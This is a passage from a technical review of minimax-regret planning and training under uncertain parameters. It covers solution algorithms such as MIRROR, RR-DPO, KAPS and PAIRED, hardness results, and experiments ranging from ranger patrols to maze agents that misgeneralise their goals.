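In round 1, S enters because it is the best scheme at p = 0. The planner switches to S, and nature replies with p = 1. In round 3, X and S each have an average regret of 21 against nature's strategy, but Y's is only 13.6, so Y enters. In round 4, neither side can improve, and the planner has reached the mix of X and Y given earlier. The planner no longer uses S, although S still sets the benchmark of 30 at p = 0.

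The last two columns also give bounds on the lowest achievable maximum regret. Nature's best reply gives an upper bound, which is the maximum regret of the planner's current strategy. The planner's best reply gives a lower bound, because no policy can have a maximum regret below its average regret against nature's strategy. After round 3, the planner knows that the value is between 13.6 and 21, and could stop there if that were good enough.

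If both sides have finitely many options, the method must end because it can add each option only once, but it could take a very large number of rounds. In linear problems with separate intervals, each reply requires only one ordinary optimisation. The planner's reply is the best choice at nature's average costs, and nature's reply comes from the adjusted-cost rule. Gilbert and Spanjaard found this method faster in practice than an earlier one with a better theoretical guarantee.

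### The least favourable prior

Nature's strategy in this game is a probability distribution over parameter settings, so it has the same form as a prior. As shown earlier, the policy that minimises expected regret under any single prior also maximises expected reward. The planner's best reply in each round is therefore the policy that maximises expected reward under nature's current strategy. Xu and colleagues and Killian and colleagues rely on this to compute the planner's replies with standard reward-maximising methods.

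Nature's final strategy is called the least favourable prior, which makes the lowest achievable expected regret as high as possible. If p were 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, scheme S would have an expected regret of 7. If that probability were 0.7, X would have an expected regret of 9. The lowest achievable expected regret peaks at 15.7, when that probability is 10/21, or about 0.476.

So the minimax-regret policy also maximises expected reward, but under a prior derived from the calculation rather than from the planner's beliefs. This prior depends on the policies available. With only X and S, it assigns p = 1 a probability of 0.3, and adding Y raises this to 0.476.

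The least favourable prior alone does not determine the minimax-regret policy. Under this prior, X and Y both earn 47.6 on average, and so does any random choice between them. A reward maximiser could therefore always choose X, a policy whose maximum regret is 30. The probabilities of 2/7 and 5/7 come from requiring regret to be equal at p = 0 and p = 1.

The link between the two criteria also depends on the planner being able to randomise. The best single scheme, Y, has a maximum regret of 22, and further rounds would not close the gap between this and the lower bound of 15.7. The bound still helps in the search for the best choice without randomisation. Gilbert and Spanjaard divide the possible choices into groups and calculate such a bound for each. They can discard any group whose bound is higher than the maximum regret of a choice they have already found.

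### Using reinforcement learning to find the replies

For large MDPs, even finding the best policy for known parameters can take too long. MIRROR, Xu and colleagues' algorithm for ranger patrols, uses reinforcement learning for both oracles, trying out policies in a simulator and adjusting a neural network to increase the policies' scores. Each policy divides the rangers' time among 25 to 100 one-kilometre squares of a park, each with its own uncertain attractiveness to poachers.

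Nature's oracle is harder to build than the planner's. The planner's oracle can ignore the benchmark, which is the reward from the best possible patrols, because it stays constant while nature's strategy is fixed. Nature's oracle changes the parameters, which affects both the benchmark and the reward from the planner's patrols. Strictly, it would have to solve a new planning problem for every set of parameters it tried.

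MIRROR avoids this by training a rival patrol policy and the parameters together. It adjusts both to widen the gap between the rival's reward and the reward from the planner's current strategy. Each update changes the rival, the parameters or both.

The learned policies are not always the best replies. Xu and colleagues noticed that a policy trained for one set of parameters sometimes earned less under those parameters than a policy trained for another set. They therefore also train policies on slightly altered versions of the parameters that nature's oracle finds, and add all these policies to the planner's list. Extra policies add little work, because measuring a policy's reward is much easier than training it, and policies that don't help get no probability when the game is solved.

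Killian and colleagues found that this approach could not learn good policies for restless bandits with as few as five arms, because the number of combinations of states and actions grows too quickly. Their algorithm, RR-DPO, applies a penalty to each action so that it can train a separate small network for every arm. Another network learns the size of the penalty, which rises when the arms together use more than the budget and falls when they use less. RR-DPO does not enforce the budget during training, because it needs to measure how much the arms would use at each penalty, but it always enforces the budget when choosing real actions.

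For nature's oracle, RR-DPO trains two learners together. One looks for the best policy under the current parameters. The other changes the parameters to increase the difference between that policy's reward and the reward of the planner's current strategy. Each learner's problem changes as the other learns. To make training more stable, the network that estimates each learner's future reward also receives the other learner's actions as input.

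Both papers prove that their algorithms converge, but the proofs assume that every oracle returns a true best reply. Xu and colleagues' proof also assumes that the game has either a finite number of strategies or strategies and regrets that vary continuously. Under these assumptions, MIRROR stops after a finite number of rounds with a maximum regret within a chosen tolerance of the minimum.

Killian and colleagues assume two actions per arm and a finite set of parameter values, which means rounding nature's choices to those values. In their proof, they also treat the Whittle index policy as a best reply. That policy is only asymptotically optimal, so it may be suboptimal when there are few arms.

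Reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find best replies, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They also stopped after at most 10 rounds, and Killian and colleagues stopped after 6. The proofs therefore support the design of the algorithms but do not guarantee the quality of the policies they produced.

An error by nature's oracle can make the method understate a policy's maximum regret. Suppose that in round 2 of the calling example, nature's oracle failed to find p = 1 and returned p = 0 again. The method would stop and report that S has no regret, although its maximum regret is 70. If the planner's oracle instead missed Y in round 3, the method would stop at a mix of X and S and correctly report its maximum regret as 21, although a lower maximum regret is possible.

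### Planning with a list of candidate models

Other planners replace the intervals with a finite list of complete parameter settings, each of which defines one MDP. This makes a policy's maximum regret easy to calculate, because a program can compute the policy's regret in each MDP and take the largest.

In *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues write the search for a policy as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables. The variables include the probability of each action in each state and the policy's value in each MDP. The solver minimises one more variable, which must be at least as large as the policy's regret in every MDP.

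The difficulty is that a state's value multiplies the probability of each action by the value of that action, and both are variables. If the policy is deterministic, each probability is 0 or 1, and linear constraints can switch the action's value off or on exactly. For randomised policies, Ahmed and colleagues rewrite the product of two variables a and b as a difference of squares:

ab = [(a + b)/2]² − [(a − b)/2]²

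They then approximate each square with a series of straight lines. Using more lines reduces the error but makes the program slower to solve.

Settings sampled from inside the intervals can miss the worst one. If a planner sampled only p = 0.2 and p = 0.8 for the three calling schemes, the maximum regret would appear to be 11.6 for X and 13.6 for Y. The planner would choose X, although the true maximums are 30 for X and 22 for Y. Ahmed and colleagues try to reduce this problem by generating extra samples and keeping those whose best policies differ most from one another.

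They also propose a substitute for regret that is faster to compute. It adds up, over all the steps, the gap between the chosen action's immediate reward and the highest immediate reward available in that state, ignoring what happens later. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and ends the process, while another gives nothing now but leads to a reward of 10. The substitute gives the first action a score of 0 and the second a score of 1, so it favours the first, even though that action has a regret of 9.

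Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, correct this by including later consequences at each step. They work with costs instead of rewards, and define the gap of an action as the extra cost of taking it once and then following the best policy, compared with following the best policy from the start. In a single known MDP, the regret of a policy from state s is

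reg(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × [gap(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × reg(s′)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′. The second sum runs over all possible next states. In the previous example, the gap would correctly be 9 for the first action and 0 for the second.

Rigter and colleagues' algorithm goes through the states repeatedly. In each state it chooses the action with the lowest total of gap and later regret under the worst MDP on the list, which may be a different MDP at every step. They state that the result is exact when the uncertainties in different states and actions are independent, but a small example shows that it can be inexact even then.

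Suppose a driver can take road B, which takes from 0 to 6 hours, or go to a junction, which takes no time to reach. From the junction, road C takes from 0 to 10 hours and road D takes exactly 4. The maximum regret is 4 hours for D, 6 for B and 10 for C, so the minimax-regret policy is to go to the junction and take D.

At the junction, the algorithm calculates that taking D could lose 4 hours, if C takes no time. At the start, it calculates that going to the junction could lose another 4 hours, if B takes no time and C takes at least 4 hours. The total is 8, which is more than the 6 for B, so it chooses B. But C can't take both no time and at least 4 hours. The algorithm overestimates regret, even though the times of B and C are independent, because the benchmark at each step depends on the whole parameter setting and the algorithm can assume a different setting at each step.

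The total is still an upper limit on regret, because nature could choose the same MDP at every step. Rigter and colleagues describe a way to tighten this limit by requiring nature to keep the same MDP for n steps at a time. They designed it for linked uncertainties. With n = 2, a single setting would cover the driver's whole journey and the algorithm would choose D. Larger values of n take more computation, because the number of states reachable in n steps can grow exponentially with n.

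Lutz and colleagues use branch and bound to search for the best deterministic policy. Their algorithm, KAPS, can prepare several policies for use once the true MDP is known, but it also works for a single policy. It starts with all policies in one group, then picks a state and an action and splits the group into policies that take that action in that state and policies that don't.

For each group, KAPS finds the best value that the remaining actions allow in each MDP separately. It then compares this value with the best value when all actions are allowed. The largest gap across the MDPs is a lower bound on the maximum regret of every policy in the group. KAPS discards the group if this bound is at least the maximum regret of a policy already found. To find good policies early, it averages the MDPs and tries the policy that is best for the average.

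With the calling schemes and the values p = 0 and p = 1, a group that must use S has a bound of 70. If the search has already found Y, with a maximum regret of 22, it can discard that group. A group that excludes only Y has a bound of 0, because S is best at p = 0 and X is best at p = 1. Every scheme in that group has a maximum regret of at least 30, but the bound is too low for the search to discard the group, so it has to split the group again.

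### How hard the problem is

When items have separate cost intervals, randomising the choice among them can make the calculation much easier. Mastin and colleagues proved that the best randomised choice can be found in polynomial time if the ordinary problem, with known costs, can be solved in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

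Gilbert and Spanjaard note that most such problems become NP-hard without randomisation. Grüne, Orlin and Wulf (2026) give examples of both kinds in *Linear Objective Problems*. Finding the minimum-weight set of links whose removal cuts a network in two can still be done in polynomial time. Finding the shortest path, or the minimum-weight set of links that connects every point, becomes NP-hard. A program can still compute the maximum regret of a given path quickly, but it may have to search through very many paths to find the one with the lowest maximum regret.

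The problem is even harder when its ordinary version is NP-hard. Grüne and colleagues prove that minimax regret without randomisation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for more than 50 such problems, including the travelling salesman problem and the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items within a weight limit). This class contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible reply?" Under standard assumptions, no integer program of reasonable size can express these problems, so exact methods need formulations that grow exponentially.

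For uncertain MDPs, the difficulty depends partly on how the planner describes the uncertainty:

| Problem | Checking one policy | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list of MDPs, deterministic policies | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Independent uncertain probabilities, randomised policies | coNP-hard | NP-hard and coNP-hard |
| Linked uncertain probabilities, randomised policies | As hard as checking that a polynomial is never positive in a given region | At least as hard as checking one policy |

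All of these policies choose actions using only the current state. For the first row, Lutz and colleagues show that even finding a single policy is as hard as solving 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses. They turn each variable into a state with two actions, true and false, and each clause into an MDP that gives a reward of 1 if the policy's actions satisfy the clause. A policy has zero regret in every MDP only if its actions satisfy every clause.

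The other two rows come from Engelen and colleagues. Checking whether a policy's regret stays within a limit for every parameter setting is coNP-hard, even if the uncertain probabilities are independent and the process never returns to an earlier step. One bad setting is enough to show that the regret exceeds the limit, but showing that no such setting exists may mean ruling out exponentially many. With the same restrictions on the process, finding the deterministic policy with the lowest maximum regret is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

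A program can find the best policy for an MDP with known parameters in polynomial time. Plug-in policies are therefore clearly easier to compute than minimax-regret policies in ordinary MDPs. The advantage is smaller in restless bandits, where planning is PSPACE-hard even with known parameters.

The hardness results are for the worst cases of each kind of problem, and a problem's size does not reliably predict how hard it is in practice. Lutz and colleagues found a provably best deterministic policy for a maintenance problem with 501 states in 9 seconds, but could not do so within five minutes for a 64-state grid with uncertain holes in the ice.

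## Planning experiments that compare the policies

Several groups have used simulated planning problems to measure the gap between a plug-in policy's maximum regret and the minimum achievable. This gap grows without limit in the two-arm proof, but in tests on networks with uncertain costs, the midpoint policy's maximum regret was usually close to the minimum.

### Phone calls and epidemics

Killian and colleagues built a synthetic problem to show how plug-in policies can go wrong. It has three types of arm, U, V and W. A good arm gives a reward of 1 at each step and a bad arm gives nothing. A bad arm becomes good at the next step with probability 0.5, whether or not the planner acts on it. A good arm stays good with probability p if the planner acts on it, and otherwise turns bad at the next step. The value of p lies between 0 and 1 for U, between 0.05 and 0.90 for V, and between 0.10 and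 0.95 for W.

The planner should act on the good arms with the highest p, so a plug-in policy amounts to a ranking of the three types. Each way of choosing the assumed values gives a different ranking, and for each ranking there are possible values that make the reverse order correct:

| Assumed values | U | V | W | Ranking | Values that reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ends (pessimistic) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | W, V, U | U = 1, V = 0.5, W = 0.1 |
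| Midpoints (mean) | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.525 | W, U, V | V = 0.9, U = 0.5, W = 0.1 |
| Upper ends (optimistic) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | U, W, V | V = 0.9, W = 0.1, U = 0 |

Suppose one arm of each type is good and the planner can act on only one. The pessimistic and midpoint planners both choose W. If W's probability is 0.10 and U's is 1, their regret is 0.90. The optimistic planner chooses U and could have a regret of 0.95. A planner who chooses randomly among U, V and W, with probabilities of about 35%, 30% and 35%, has a maximum regret of 0.60, the lowest possible.

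In the full experiment, the planner had many arms and ten steps. Killian and colleagues compared their algorithm, RR-DPO, with five baselines. Three calculated policies for the lower ends, midpoints and upper ends of the intervals, respectively. The fourth used reinforcement learning to find a policy for the midpoints, and the fifth chose arms at random. Across a range of budgets and numbers of arms, RR-DPO's maximum regret over 50 random repetitions was about half that of the baselines.

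The second test used ARMMAN's programme. Each simulated mother is in one of three states, which give rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 a week, and six of her transition probabilities are uncertain. Four of these have intervals 0.5 wide, and the other two, for staying in the best state, have intervals from 0 to 1. In each repetition, the researchers randomly drew a narrower range within each interval, so the planner faced less uncertainty than these widths imply. RR-DPO's maximum regret was again around 50% lower than the best baseline's.

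In the third test, each arm is a region with an infectious disease. A person has between 1 and 10 contacts per step, and each contact with an infected person passes on the disease with a probability between 0.5 and 0.99. The planner can spend 1 unit on messages about physical distancing, which divide the number of contacts by some factor, or 2 units on masks, which divide the chance of infection by another. Each factor could be anywhere from 1 (no effect) to 10. RR-DPO again had the lowest maximum regret.

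Its advantage persisted with intervals a half or a quarter as wide. When the horizon increased from 10 steps to 100, its maximum regret stayed low, and the reduction relative to the baselines reached about 60%.

### Ranger patrols

Xu and colleagues began with seven years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, including 138,000 GPS points from ranger patrols. They found that more patrolling in an area made poaching less likely there in the following period but more likely in neighbouring areas, so the rangers deter poachers partly by moving them elsewhere.

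Their simulator includes both effects. It converts each square's uncertain attractiveness to poachers into a probability of attack. In the standard set-up, each range of attractiveness is up to 3 units wide. If a range 3 units wide were centred on zero, the probability of an attack on an unpatrolled square with unpatrolled neighbours could be anything from 18% to 82%. The reward is the number of animals alive at the end.

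The researchers compared MIRROR with the midpoint policy, a random policy, a method that aims for maximin reward, and a version of that method whose opponent maximises regret instead. MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting they tried, including different park sizes, patrol budgets and strengths of deterrence.

As the number of steps increased, MIRROR's maximum regret rose only mildly, while that of the baselines rose significantly. This may be because, in the model, patrols affect where poachers go next and animals lost early cannot reproduce, so losses from a wrong guess about the poachers can build up. The model does not discount these later losses.

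Xu and colleagues chose the simulated deterrence themselves instead of using the value estimated from the park's records. They varied it to see how much it mattered, but the results do not show how much wildlife either policy would save in the real park.

### Plans based on an averaged model

Lutz and colleagues published the most detailed recent comparison in August 2026. They used lists of candidate MDPs instead of intervals, so the maximum regrets are exact. One baseline averages the rewards and transition probabilities of all the candidates and finds the best policy for the averaged MDP. Another finds the best policy for each candidate, tests it on all the others, and keeps the one with the lowest maximum regret. Both baselines are plug-in policies, and all policies in the study are deterministic.

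The table shows nine of their 13 problems:

| Problem | States | Candidate models | Maximum regret of averaged-model policy | Maximum regret of best single-model policy | Lowest maximum regret found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 35.4 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Disaster Rescue, large | 100 | 20 | 3.33 | 1.58 | 1.06 |
| Disaster Rescue, small | 32 | 12 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Cliff Walking | 35 | 5 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.66 |
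| Frozen Lake, 6 × 6 | 36 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Maintenance, large | 501 | 18 | 63.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Maintenance, small | 6 | 18 | 580 | 555 | 555 |
| Power management | 18 | 6 | 5.92 | 5.92 | 5.92 |
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Across the 13 problems, the averaged-model policy's maximum regret is typically about 8% above the lowest found, but on Taxi and the large Disaster Rescue problem it is roughly three times the lowest. In four problems, including the large Disaster Rescue and the 6 × 6 Frozen Lake, the researchers could not prove that the best policy found was optimal, so the true gap there may be larger.

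In the Taxi problem, a driver can collect and deliver a passenger or decline the job at no cost. Weather and the passenger's reliability are uncertain, and a delivery pays at most 35. The averaged-model policy has a regret of 35.4 in one of the six models, so its value there must be negative, and the driver would have done better to decline.

In the small Disaster Rescue problem, each ordinary step costs 0.5, so the gap of 0.24 between the two policies is about half the cost of one ordinary step.

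### Why the policies sometimes agree

In the maintenance problem, the models differ only in the costs of repairing and replacing a machine. Repair costs 0.5, 1.7 or 2.9, and replacement costs a whole number from 1 to 6, which gives 18 models. The value of a policy is linear in these costs, so the averaged-model policy also maximises expected reward for a planner who considers all 18 models equally likely. Every combination of costs has a mirror image about the average among the models, so the factor-two theorem applies, but the actual excess was only 4% to 8%.

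Disaster Rescue does not meet the linearity condition, because the obstacles are in different places in different models. A team that tries to enter a blocked square succeeds only 5% of the time and otherwise stays where it is. Suppose a square is blocked in one of 12 maps. In the averaged model, an attempt to enter it succeeds with probability (11 + 0.05)/12, or 92%, so the expected number of attempts is 1.09, ignoring sideways drift. The team would actually need one attempt in 11 of the maps and an average of 20 in the other, for an overall average of 2.58. The averaged model therefore underestimates the danger of that square, even for a planner who cares only about average cost.

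In the power-management problem, a device must decide when to sleep and when to process requests, without knowing how often requests arrive or what energy costs. Lutz and colleagues found that two policies are enough to cover all six models with no regret. This makes it less surprising that both plug-in methods matched the minimum.

The tie on the smallest Frozen Lake problem has a different cause. A walker on slippery ice earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for falling into a hole. A minimum regret of 1.00 means that every deterministic policy almost certainly fails in some layout where another policy would almost certainly succeed. Changing the criterion can't help here because every available policy has the same worst case.

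### When an approximation has more regret than a plug-in policy

A policy chosen to minimise maximum regret can still have high regret if the calculation is poor. In early experiments on inventory control and disaster rescue, Ahmed and colleagues found that using short-sighted substitutes for regret gave policies with lower maximum regret than approximating it directly. The best results came from a method that looks for a policy whose regret cannot be reduced by changing the policy at any single time step.

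Their other substitute, which adds up shortfalls in immediate reward, did badly in later tests. In the comparison by Lutz and colleagues, a refined version of it had a higher maximum regret than the averaged-model policy on seven of the 13 problems, including power management, where the figures were 31.5 and 5.92. Even an exact method can fail if it runs out of time. On the large Disaster Rescue problem, Ahmed and colleagues' mixed-integer program had only reduced maximum regret to 9.28 after five minutes, while the averaged-model policy took less than a second to compute and had a maximum regret of 3.33.

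Rigter and colleagues tested their algorithm on medical treatment, disaster rescue and the navigation of an underwater glider in uncertain currents. The medical problem has 20 levels of health, three treatments and patients who respond differently to each. The algorithm generally had a significantly lower maximum regret than the baselines, which included an averaged-model policy. The mixed-integer program was the exception because it also did well, but it was too slow for the medical problem.

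They then tested the policies on 100 new models not used in planning. Scores were fractions of the highest maximum regret among the methods, so lower is better. On the glider problem, average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.81 for the original models and from 0.65 to 0.85 for the new ones. On the medical problem, the range narrowed from 0.50–0.91 to 0.57–0.87. The choice of method still mattered on the new models, but less than on the original ones.

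### Preparing several policies in advance

A planner may learn the parameters shortly before acting, but too late to design, approve or practise a new policy. Lutz and colleagues give the example of a rescue team that surveys a disaster area before going in. The team can prepare a few policies and use the most suitable one once it knows which routes are blocked. The maximum regret of a set of policies Π is then

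max over w in W of [V*(w) − max over π in Π of V(π, w)]

The second maximum is there because the planner chooses from the set after learning w.

In every problem, adding the second policy reduced regret the most. On power management and the smallest Frozen Lake problem, it reduced regret to zero. For the maintenance problem, the algorithm found a provably optimal pair of policies within about 100 seconds, even with 100 candidate models or about 500 states.

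The Frozen Lake result also shows how much the study's restriction to deterministic policies matters. Since one of the two prepared policies is always best, a planner who can't learn the layout could choose between them by tossing a coin before starting. The planner would then pick the right one half the time, so the maximum regret would be at most 0.5, compared with 1.00 for the best deterministic policy.

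Engelen and colleagues illustrate the benefit of prepared policies with the device described earlier. The device has an unknown amount of slip, p, and works with probability 1 − (p − c)² for a calibration c, which must be a multiple of 1/8. With only c = 1/2 prepared, the maximum regret is 1/4, which occurs when p is 0 or 1. With calibrations at 0, 1/2 and 1, p is never more than 1/4 from one of them, and the maximum regret falls to 1/16. With five calibrations spaced 1/4 apart, it falls to 1/64.

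Maximum regret depends on where the calibrations lie as well as how many there are. Two calibrations at 1/4 and 3/4 also have a maximum regret of 1/16, because again p is never more than 1/4 from one of them. The set of three has two of its calibrations at the ends of the range. Moving these to 1/8 and 7/8 would halve its maximum regret to 1/32.

Engelen and colleagues also tested a drone flying in uncertain wind and a data centre with uncertain cooling and air pressure:

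| Number of policies | Drone, 1,813 states | Data centre, 330 states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.126 | 14.28 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 2.82 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.80 |

These figures are estimates from 1,000 random parameter settings, which may not include the worst one, so they understate the true maximum regret. The single policy in the first row is not a minimax-regret policy. The researchers chose it because its pattern of regret was closest to the average pattern among 100 candidates. A true minimax-regret policy might have made the second policy look less valuable.

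The calculation assumes that the planner always picks the best policy from the set, but finding that policy by trial and error was slow. With ten policies for the data centre, the planner had identified the best one in only about half the runs after 10,000 trials, although the policy it recommended by then was almost as good. A computer system may be able to run that many trials, but a health programme with weekly calls can't.

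### How the studies measured regret

An exact minimax-regret policy has, by definition, the lowest maximum regret of any policy available to the planner. The experiments show how much higher the maximum regret of other policies is and whether an algorithm can find a minimax-regret policy. They don't show that maximum regret is the right criterion. Xu and colleagues say they would not expect a maximin-reward method to do much better than the midpoint policy on maximum regret.

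RR-DPO and MIRROR also have a built-in advantage over the baseline policies. Both start with the baselines on the planner's list and then find the best mix of everything on it. On the parameter settings found so far, that mix can't have a higher maximum regret than any baseline, since the planner could always give that baseline a probability of 1. A comparison on those settings therefore shows only how much the mix reduces maximum regret.

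The search for the worst setting is approximate, and Killian and colleagues did not apply it equally. After running RR-DPO, they searched for a new worst setting for each baseline, but for their own policy they used the regret calculated in the game that had produced it. The algorithm had searched for bad settings while building that policy, but a new search against the final version might have found a worse one. Xu and colleagues used the same list of policies to calculate regret for every method.

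Measuring regret also requires the value of the best possible policy for each setting. Neither study could compute this exactly, so both used the best policy that any method had found. This understates every policy's regret and can exaggerate percentage reductions. Suppose two policies have measured regrets of 100 and 50 under the same setting, a reduction of 50%. If the best possible policy would earn 20 more than the best one found, the true regrets are 120 and 70, a reduction of 42%.

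Part of the gain may come from randomisation. RR-DPO and MIRROR produce randomised policies, whose scores are averaged over the random draw, while most of the baselines are single policies. In the three-arm example, the lowest maximum regret of any single choice is 0.90, which the midpoint policy already achieves, so the whole reduction to 0.60 comes from mixing. A planner who must commit to one policy would need a comparison with the best single policy, which Lutz and colleagues provide.

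None of these comparisons includes a planner that averages value over a prior when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Its policy can differ considerably from the averaged-model policy, as the calculation for Disaster Rescue shows. An expected-reward planner would take into account the rare map in which a square takes 20 attempts to enter, and might avoid that square for this reason alone. Some of the regret that the studies attribute to reward maximisation may therefore come from planning with averaged transition probabilities.

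### The cost in average reward

A planner who accepts a lower average reward in return for a smaller maximum regret needs to know how much each falls. In their experiments, Killian, Xu, Rigter, Lutz and their colleagues compare policies by maximum regret but do not report the average rewards of the same policies.

Their results still limit how much expected reward the lowest-regret policy can give up, because a policy's maximum regret also limits how far it can fall behind on average. On the small Disaster Rescue problem, the loss is at most 0.34, less than the penalty for one step, whatever prior the planner holds over the 12 maps. On Taxi the limit is 12.5, a large share of the reward of 25 or 35 for a delivery. The actual loss could be much smaller.

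The three-arm example is simple enough to calculate exactly. If the prior's means are at the midpoints, always acting on W earns 0.525 on average, and the minimax-regret mix earns about 0.50. With the mix, the planner gives up 4% to 5% of the average reward and reduces the maximum regret by a third.

This gives up little expected benefit because the three midpoints are so close together. By contrast, if the health agency described earlier treats 75% of its patients instead of all of them, it reduces its maximum regret by a quarter but also gives up a quarter of the expected benefit, assuming the prior's mean is at the midpoint.

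## Training learned agents on average reward or on greatest regret

Developers of robots and game-playing programs often train an agent instead of calculating a policy. The agent is usually a neural network that turns observations into actions, and it is trained in thousands of simulated environments. Each environment has its own parameter setting, such as where the walls of a maze stand or how slippery a floor is. How the simulator picks these environments determines which criterion the training approximates.

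An agent trained in randomly drawn simulated environments learns to do well on average. This method, called domain randomisation, approximates maximising expected reward with the training distribution as the prior. Repeatedly choosing environments in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward is instead meant to produce a minimax-regret policy. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) drew this comparison and matched a third method, choosing the environments where the agent earns least, to maximin reward.

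Unlike the planners described so far, a learned agent can often see which environment it is in. A planner who can't tell whether arm A or arm B is better risks some regret under any policy. An agent that sees the whole maze could in principle take the best route through every maze and have no regret anywhere. That policy would also have the highest expected reward under any prior, so it would be optimal under both criteria. The criteria can lead to different agents when training doesn't reach this policy, or when the agent can't see everything it needs.

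### Why lowering reward produces impossible environments

An adversary is a program that chooses or builds the training environments. If its only objective is to reduce the agent's reward, it can do so in a maze by walling off the goal. The agent then earns nothing whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tried adversaries of this kind on mazes where a simulated mouse looks for cheese. About 18% of the ordinary random mazes had no route to the cheese, but for most training mixes, around 80% of the mazes the adversaries stored for training had none. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

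*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car. If the adversary can combine an extreme snowstorm with a high starting speed, every policy crashes in the worst case, and training on that case does not teach the car to drive in good weather. Their method estimates which conditions the car could survive and trains for safety in those. In simulated control tasks, it kept the system safe in over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than the best existing method.

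An adversary that looks for high regret gains nothing by building an unsolvable maze, because regret there is zero. Regret was also zero for the calling schemes when the phone network failed.

### How PAIRED estimates regret with two agents

PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues introduced, uses a second agent in place of the unknown best policy, much as MIRROR used a rival patrol policy. It repeats four steps:

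1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the starting point, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time.
2. The protagonist, which is the agent that the developer wants to train, tries the maze several times. A second agent, the antagonist, does the same.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's highest reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to reduce it.

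The mazes get harder as the protagonist improves. Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 0.9 in a short maze and 0.5 in a long one, because slower solutions are rewarded less. If the antagonist can solve both mazes and the protagonist can solve neither, the estimated regret equals these rewards, so the adversary builds short mazes. Once the protagonist solves short mazes as well as the antagonist does, the estimated regret there is zero, and the adversary can get more regret from long ones.

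Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly make their best reply. Training may never reach such an equilibrium. *SPADE* (2026) describes a 2025 proof that a related method does converge, but only to a first-order equilibrium, where small adjustments bring no gain but large ones might.

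They also show when a minimax-regret agent will succeed wherever success is possible. Suppose a success earns between 0.8 and 1, a failure earns between 0 and 0.1, and some policy succeeds in every solvable environment. That policy's regret is at most 0.2 anywhere, while a policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret of at least 0.7 there, so a minimax-regret policy can't fail in a solvable environment. The argument holds only if the gap between success and failure is wider than the range of rewards within each, which would not be true if a success could earn as little as 0.2.

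The researchers tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed. PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials in a labyrinth and 18% in another difficult maze. Agents trained against a reward-lowering adversary reached it in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes never reached the goal in either.

Later methods have mostly replaced PAIRED's trained adversary with a store of randomly generated environments, and replay those with the highest estimated regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that these replay methods generally do better than PAIRED.

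### When revealing environments are rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret to address goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. If the cheese is in the top-left corner of nearly every training maze, a mouse that has learned to run to the corner will do almost as well in training as one that has learned to find cheese, because the two behave differently only when the cheese is elsewhere.

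Their first theorem shows that training on average reward can fail to correct this mistake. Suppose the reward in every maze is between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training mazes are revealing. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the highest possible average could produce this mouse. If 90% of mazes were revealing after training, and the mouse got a reward of 0 in them when it could have got 1, its average loss would be 0.9.

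The second theorem covers training that gets within 0.01 of the lowest possible maximum regret. If the agent can see the whole maze, that lowest value is zero, so the agent's regret is at most 0.01 in every maze, and so is its average regret over any mix of those mazes. This rules out the mouse that runs to the corner, because its regret in a revealing maze can be as high as 1.

The contrast depends on training being approximate, because an agent that maximised average reward exactly would have to behave optimally in every maze that training could produce, however rare. The first theorem shows only that a wrong goal is possible. Whether an agent learns it depends partly on which features are easiest to pick up. In one test, the mouse had to find cheese that was usually on a dish. Random training often produced agents that went for the dish when six layers of the input marked its position,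 but much less often when only one did.

The main experiments used three types of maze:

| Maze | Ordinary version | Revealing version | Share of revealing mazes at which random training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

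In the third type, an agent needs a key to open each chest but earns a reward only for opening chests. Agents that learned the wrong goal collected more keys than they could use.

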